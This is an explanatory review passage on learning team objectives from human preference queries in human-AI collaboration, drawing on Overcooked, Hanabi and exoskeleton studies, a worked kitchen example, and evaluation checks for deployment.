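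Researchers can also test the reward network directly, for instance by checking how often it correctly predicts the answers to new queries that show the human's real behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) evaluates both the learned reward functions and the behaviour of agents trained on them, but only for agents that act alone. Both evaluations are useful because a network can predict most answers correctly and still be wrong about the few situations that determine the best policy.

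When the human has several policies, the evaluation should also include an agent that trains on the true reward and receives the human's current plan as an input. In the kitchen, with a human who alternates, this agent earns 3.5, while an agent trained without the plan earns 2.5. Both train on the true reward, so the difference of 1 is due to the missing plan rather than to reward learning. Comparing 2.5 with the 4 that the pair can earn when the human always serves would overstate this loss, because part of that gap comes from the human's choice to cook half the time.

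### Practising with an imitation of the human

Research outside preference learning has tested agents that know the true reward but practise with a partner unlike the one they later play with. In the cooking game Overcooked, both players earn 20 points for each soup they serve, and the agent sees those points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well with their copies but far worse with a simulated human. They had learned to rely on their partner playing optimally, which people often don't do.

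Carroll and colleagues then replaced the copy with an imitation of a person. They recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchen layouts and trained a network to predict a player's next action from the situation, a method called behaviour cloning. An agent that practised with this network did much better than one that practised with the copy when both were paired with the simulated human, which had been built from separate recordings. Its performance was also closer to that of an agent that had practised with the simulated human itself. With real people, the advantage was smaller but remained in most layouts, although the network predicted their actions much less accurately.

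The kitchen example suggests why a rough imitation can be enough. If the human always cooks, the agent learns to fetch when trained with any imitation that cooks more than two-thirds of the time, so an imitation that is right 70% of the time leads to the same policy as a perfect one.

An inaccurate model of the partner can also make an agent perform worse. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that computed its moves from the imitation instead of practising with it. The planner did well with an exact model of its partner, but could do much worse with an inaccurate one because the two players got stuck. The imitation networks also sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers added a rule that made a random move in such cases. Agents that learned by practice did best when they started with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the imitation.

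Bhambri and colleagues suggest behaviour cloning as a next step. The partial-access condition already provides the data for it. In Cheetah, the human acts for 100,000 steps before the random actions begin, and a model trained to imitate the human on those steps could replace the random actions. The clips in later queries would then also look more like the human's real behaviour, so a person judging them would have less reason to reject a clip because of how their own half of the team acts.

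*BCR-DRL* (2024), a method for Overcooked that gives the agent extra rewards for useful exploration, reports improvements even when the model of the human acts at random. Training with a random partner therefore does not always fail, at least when the agent sees the game's own reward and has other help with exploration. The paper compares its method with other training methods in the same game, so it does not show that a random partner is as good as a realistic one.

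### Practising with many different partners

Building a model that imitates people requires recordings of them. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play (FCP), which doesn't need recordings. It first trains a varied set of simulated partners, saving copies from early in training, when they were still unskilled, and then trains the agent to work with the whole set. Bhambri and colleagues follow this line of work when they draw a new human policy for each episode.

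Training partners who vary in skill may not vary in what they prefer. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions may pick up only tomatoes. An agent trained by FCP added onions to the person's tomato soup anyway, and the mixed soups earned nothing. Yu and colleagues instead train the agent with simulated partners who have biases. Such a partner resembles the human with objective B, who can do every job in the kitchen but would much rather not serve.

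Practice with varied partners helps only if the agent can tell them apart. In the kitchen, an agent that practises equally with cooks and servers, and acts before it has seen anything, learns to clear every time, the same policy it would learn from random actions. In Overcooked, by contrast, the agent has hundreds of steps to notice that its partner keeps walking past the onions.

The agent in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments has this opportunity too, because the human keeps the same policy for a whole episode, but they restrict policies to depend only on the current state. The agent may be able to tell from that state which of the three human policies is in use if they produce clearly different movements, but if they look alike when the agent has to act, it would need a memory of earlier steps to distinguish them. An agent with memory would be a natural addition to their comparison and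 might recover part of the loss without any change to reward learning.

### Inferring the plan or agreeing on one

The agent can also try to predict what the human is about to do, instead of preparing for the average partner. Suppose the human with objective A alternates evenly between plans, and the agent gets a hint before it acts, such as a glance towards the stove. The hint is right with probability q, whichever plan the human has. If it points to serving, the agent should clear. If it points to cooking, fetching earns 3q and clearing earns 4 − 3q, so the agent should fetch only if q is above two-thirds. An agent that follows the hint then earns 3q + 0.5 on average, which is 3.2 for a hint that is right 90% of the time. A hint that is right 60% of the time doesn't help, because the agent would clear whatever the hint was.

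Any method that predicts the human's plan therefore has to be accurate enough to change the agent's action, and a modest improvement over guessing may bring no benefit.

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, predicts the human's next action, and STUN estimates a partner's objective, but true rewards were available during training in both cases. An agent that learns from preference queries would have to make these predictions with a reward estimate that is still changing.

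The partners can also agree on a plan before they start. If a human with objective A is willing to do either job, they can agree on serve + clear and earn 4, which is more than the 3.5 the agent could earn by knowing the plans of a human who alternates. The human should propose the plan, since only the human knows the objective. People do not always keep to a plan, but if the human cooks 10% of the time despite having agreed to serve, the pair still averages 3.7.

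The next table compares these approaches for a human with objective A, assuming the agent already knows the reward. The agent with a hint assigns both plans equal probability.

| What the agent has | Human always cooks | Human alternates evenly |
|---|---|---|
| practice with random actions | 1 | 2.5 |
| practice with an accurate imitation | 3 | 2.5 |
| a hint that is right 90% of the time | 2.8 | 3.2 |
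| the human's plan in advance | 3 | 3.5 |
| an agreement on the best plan the human will accept | 3 | 4 |

When a human is absent from training but has steady habits, the agent can train with an imitation of them. This doesn't help when the human alternates between policies, because a perfect imitation would also alternate. Imitation therefore suits Bhambri and colleagues' partial-access condition, but in their condition with three policies the agent needs to infer the human's policy or agree on one with them.

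Information can also flow from the agent to the human. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a display to Overcooked that uses a trail of arrows and icons to show the human where the agent is likely to go next. A flexible human can then adapt to the agent, but this is less than an agreement because the human cannot propose anything. The prediction has to come from the agent's current policy, so early in training the display would show a plan that the agent may soon abandon.

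### Preference learning for teams of agents

Since 2023, separate research has applied preference learning to teams made up only of artificial agents. *O-MAPL* (2025) argues that simply extending single-agent methods is not enough, because the value of each agent's policy depends on the policies of the others. Its method trains the agents' policies directly from a fixed set of recorded behaviours and preferences, without first fitting a separate reward model.

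Leaving out the reward model removes one stage where errors can build up, but it also makes the test with four agents harder to run, since there is no reward network to freeze or inspect. More importantly, O-MAPL trains every member of the team, so it can choose policies that fit together. In a team with a human, the agent can change only its own policy. If the human keeps cooking, the pair still gets 1, even if the method has found serve + clear, the best joint plan under A.

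*M3HF* (2025) trains a team on human feedback that arrives in several phases and varies in quality, which is closer to how people behave than the perfect script in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* uses preferences about individual agents, and one of the 2025 papers it cites combines two kinds of preference, also to train several agents.

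If the agent can see or infer the human's plan, questions about the agent's part alone would be enough. Those questions cannot distinguish A from B, so an agent that must act before it knows the plan would still need answers about both parts together.

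## Testing the result with people

The training experiments simulated the human, but Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether real people find it easier to adapt to an agent or to follow a fixed plan.

### Twenty people make soup

The 20 participants played a modified version of Overcooked in a web browser. They worked with a helper agent to cook and deliver onion soup, choosing each action from a list. In one version of the game, Bhambri and colleagues told participants to adapt to the helper. In the other, which represented Specified Orchestration, participants received a plan and had to follow it.

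With the fixed plan, everyone finished the task. The results were more mixed when participants were supposed to adapt. The researchers counted someone as adapting if they took the bowl from the passing station, and as keeping to their own way if they took it from their own dispenser:

| What participants did when asked to adapt | People | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| adapted to the helper | 6 | 2 |
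| kept to their own way | 10 | 10 |
| not accounted for | 4 | not reported |

In an exact test on the 16 people in the first two rows, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is about 0.008. But participants chose whether to adapt, so those who did may have differed from the others in skill or in how they understood the instructions. Participants could also make the soup without the helper, so finishing the task is not evidence of good teamwork.

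Participants were faster with the fixed plan, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, they took 93 seconds when asked to adapt and 46 with the fixed plan, and their whole sessions lasted 121 and 76 seconds. In a table, whole sessions lasted 112 and 81 seconds, with 82 and 52 seconds of active time on the task. The difference between conditions is about 46 seconds in the text and 30 in the table. Bhambri and colleagues report that it was significant for both whole sessions (p = 0.043) and active time (p = 0.030), but it is unclear which figures they tested.

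The causes of the difference are also unclear. With the fixed plan, the interface highlighted the suggested action in red, so participants did not have to work out what to do next. This could have saved time even if they had been free to change plans. The helper may also have behaved differently, since the instructions describe it as following a fixed plan only in this version. The same people apparently played both versions, and the paper does not mention varying the order. If the fixed plan always came second, participants had more practice by then. A clearer test would highlight suggested actions in half of the games of each version and randomise the order.

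Participants also compared the workload of the two versions on a scale from 1 (most when adapting) to 7 (most with the fixed plan), where 4 meant no difference. Overall mental demand averaged 3.1 (standard deviation 1.74), so adapting was slightly more demanding on average, but the difference from 4 is only about half a standard deviation. Ratings of efficiency in completing the task averaged 3.95, almost at the midpoint, although Bhambri and colleagues write that participants felt more efficient with the fixed plan. On a separate scale from 1 to 5, frustration with deciding what to do next averaged 2.75 when adapting (standard deviation 1.59) and 2.2 with the fixed plan (standard deviation 1.4).

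The study therefore gives some evidence that people find it easier to follow a clear plan than to work out how to adapt to an unfamiliar agent. This bears on which partner should adapt. But the helper asked no preference queries and learned no reward, so the study does not test whether an agent can learn a team objective from a person's answers.

### Do people prefer the partner with the highest score?

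The scripted answers in the training experiments followed the task's own reward. If real people care about other things, an agent could do well in those experiments and still learn the wrong objective from a person. Two 2025 studies asked people what they thought of several agents they had worked with.

The first used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a limited hint, and the team earns up to 25 points by building five coloured piles in order. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, analysed results from 241 participants. Each participant played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight, and the first game with each agent was practice. The researchers paid participants an extra dollar for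 each point of their average score.

After each set of games, participants rated the agent on statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. Siu and colleagues added up six of these ratings, then checked how well various measures predicted the total. Most of the measures came from games between agents, because such measures could guide training without human partners. One of the eight agents made random legal moves, and the results depend heavily on whether it is included:

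| Measure | Correlation without the random agent | Correlation with the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| score with the human | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| score with a copy of itself | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| diversity of the agent's actions | 0.30 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| how closely each move is linked to the one before | 0.33 | 0.52 |

When the random agent was excluded, the diversity of an agent's actions predicted its teamwork rating better than the score it achieved with the person rating it. Including the random agent made the score the better predictor, because random moves are very diverse and people disliked the agent that made them. The link between successive moves predicted ratings better than the score whether or not the random agent was included. For this measure, the researchers fitted a curve with a peak because they expected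 people to prefer a moderate amount of coordination.

None of these correlations is strong. With the random agent excluded, the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings and action diversity for about 9%. Each measure from games between agents has only seven distinct values, one for each remaining agent, and three of these agents share a training method, so a few unusual agents could produce the pattern. Siu and colleagues also warn that action diversity may not matter elsewhere, since someone on a production line may want a partner who repeats actions.

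Participants' reactions to particular moves may generalise better. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent's attempt to play a card, the available information had already shown that the card was unplayable. The two agents that scored highest with unrelated agents made this mistake relatively often, and people rated them poorly. The peg-and-plate agent could have a similar problem if a movement that helps in the long run looks like a blunder to its partner.

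Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to choose directly between partners. A person and an agent caught moving targets worth different numbers of points, and the stated aim was a high team score. Each of the 287 people in the analysis played with two of five agents and picked the one they preferred, once with up to 5 targets on the screen and once with up to 15.

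One agent ignored which target the person was chasing, while another left the person's chosen targets alone. With few targets, teams with the first agent had the highest average score, but people chose that agent in only 20% of comparisons. Teams with the second agent scored almost as well, and people chose it in 65%. With many targets, the two kinds of team had similar scores, but people still chose the second agent in 62% of comparisons and the first in 23%.

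Mayer and colleagues then used a Bradley-Terry model to find what predicted these choices. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a notable effect. People preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, partners who took fewer of the targets the person was chasing. Scores and other measures of play predicted 62% of choices, while people's ratings of the agents predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. The ratings had an advantage because people gave them at about the same time as they made their choice.

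### What a task score leaves out

These studies show that task score is a poor substitute for a person's opinion of a partner. They leave open whether it is a poor team objective, because neither asked people to compare recordings of what the pair did. Someone may dislike working with an agent and still think the pair did better with it. A study could measure both judgements by asking participants which partner they prefer and which team behaviour was better.

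Still, some of the reasons people gave are about behaviour that a team objective should cover. A person who minds when the agent takes a target they were already chasing has a preference about who does what, which the team's points do not measure.

In the kitchen example, this could mislead a researcher. The task part of the reward is 4 for serve + clear and 3 for cook + fetch. Suppose a human with objective B serves only because the agent has committed to clearing tables. A researcher who scores the pair by the task part would record a 4, the best possible result. Under the human's objective, the pair earned 0 and could have earned 3.

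### People who act and also answer

The closest tests with people used exoskeletons, motorised frames that help the wearer move. The wearer and the device move the same legs, much as the two partners in the locomotion tasks share one robot body. The wearer judges each option by how it feels instead of by watching a video.

In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight people each answered 12 queries while walking on a treadmill. For each query, they walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds without any, and 20 seconds with another pattern, then said which they preferred. After each answer, the system updated a reward function based on six features of the assistance, such as when it peaked and how strongly. The walking alone took nine minutes, whereas answering 12 video queries would take about a minute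 at the speed people managed in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

Ramella and colleagues tested whether people preferred the pattern the system had learned to slightly altered versions of it. Most did so consistently, but for four of the eight people the test failed when the alteration changed how quickly the assistance built up. These people may not have noticed or cared about that feature. Because the test used only small alterations, it could not show whether a very different pattern would have been better.

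In a similar study, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), five people chose between pairs of settings over 20 rounds. Only two or three of them took part in the later treadmill and outdoor trials.

In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) studied how preferences change with conditions such as walking speed or the weight someone lifts. Their model assumes that a person has similar preferences at similar speeds, so answers at one speed also help it estimate preferences at nearby speeds. They tested it on data from nine people. With five trials per condition, its estimates for ankle assistance correlated at 0.72 with estimates based on all the data, compared with 0.64 when the model treated each speed separately. It also predicted held-out answers better. They did the analysis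 after the experiments, so it doesn't show that the wearers would have received better assistance.

Every comparison in that study was between settings at the same speed. As Baek and colleagues note, answers to such comparisons do not directly show how much a person prefers one condition to another. Comparisons in the kitchen have the same limitation when the human does the same job in both clips.

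People can also state their preferences in words while they work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants built pictures with a robot and could give it spoken requests such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one." No two participants divided the work the same way, and all but two preferred this arrangement to having the system divide the work evenly. The robot could learn about the human's plan from these requests, which is often not possible with preference queries, but it did not have to infer a reward from comparisons.

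None of these studies tests the whole approach from the peg task. A full test would require a person and an agent with separate parts in a task, queries about what both of them did, and trials in which the same person works with the trained agent.

### Deciding whether the agent is ready

The evidence so far suggests four checks before someone relies on an agent that has learned a team objective from queries:

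| Check | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| new queries, including some that vary the human's part | the learned reward mispredicts the person's answers | the answers reflect the person's plan instead of the objective |
| a comparison of the objectives that still fit the answers | the agent does not know enough to choose its behaviour | all of these objectives share the same error |
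| trials with the intended human and with a new one | the agent works badly with real people, or only with one person | rare problems, and the reason for a failure |
| separate reports of task success, workload and willingness to work with the agent again | the pair succeeds at the human's expense | problems that the person does not notice |

**New queries.** The designer should set aside some queries that the agent never trains on. Suppose the human has objective B, but the agent has learned A. If the human's action is the same in both clips of every held-out query, the agent predicts about 93% of the answers correctly at β = 1, as it would with the right objective. But if the queries compare serve + clear with each of the two cooking outcomes, it predicts only about 16% correctly, while an agent with the right objective would score 84%. The designer should report the results for these two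 kinds of query separately, because a high overall average could hide the low score on the second kind.

The designer also needs to know how consistent the person is. A human with objective A who is asked twice to choose between cook + fetch and serve + clear gives the same answer only 61% of the time, and even an agent that knows the objective can predict only 73% of the answers. Repeating some queries shows the designer how much accuracy to expect. Repeating queries does not help if the human's plan influences every answer, because the held-out answers will then be misleading in the same way.

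More than one objective may fit the human's answers, so the designer can train several reward networks on the same answers and check whether they lead to the same behaviour. If objectives A and B both still fit in the kitchen example, an agent that sees the human's choice before acting passes this check. An agent that has to help choose the plan needs more answers, or a choice that is robust across the remaining objectives.

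Because the networks can share an error, a stricter check would be to train another network to favour a different plan while still fitting the answers. If it fits them about as well, the answers are not enough to determine which plan is better. This check can still miss errors that come from misinterpreting the answers, because it depends on the answer model being right.

The intended human partner should work with the finished agent, because a good reward does not guarantee a good policy. Each trial needs to be long enough for the partners to adapt to each other. Participants in *CooT* (2025) played eight rounds in a row with each agent, and those in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) played four-minute games, longer than in many earlier Overcooked studies. Results can also depend on the random settings at the start of training, so *Unifying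 Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained eight agents with each method and randomly chose one for each of the 73 participants.

Testing the agent with a new partner can show whether it has only learned one person's habits. But the newcomer may have a different objective, in which case a poor result does not mean that the agent misunderstood the person it was meant to learn from. It helps to run some trials in which the newcomer pursues a known objective and others in which they follow their own preferences. If the agent fails, the two-by-two test of reward and partner can help explain why.

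A small number of trials can miss serious problems. Even if 20 out of 20 independent trials succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. That is far too high for a robot arm that could hit someone, so the trials cannot replace physical limits on the arm's speed and force.

A single score may not show a change in how much the human contributes. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which the agent could do most of the work by itself. The share of dishes each partner delivered changed, but the pair's performance stayed about the same. It is therefore worth recording who did what as well as whether the pair finished.

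Workload ratings can show that success took too much effort, but some people may accept hard work for a good result, so participants should also be asked whether they would work with the agent again. Their choice of partner for another round would be stronger evidence than a rating, though it might still reflect novelty or politeness. A person may also enjoy working with an agent that wastes ingredients or takes risks they haven't noticed, so a good rating should not make up for failure in the task.
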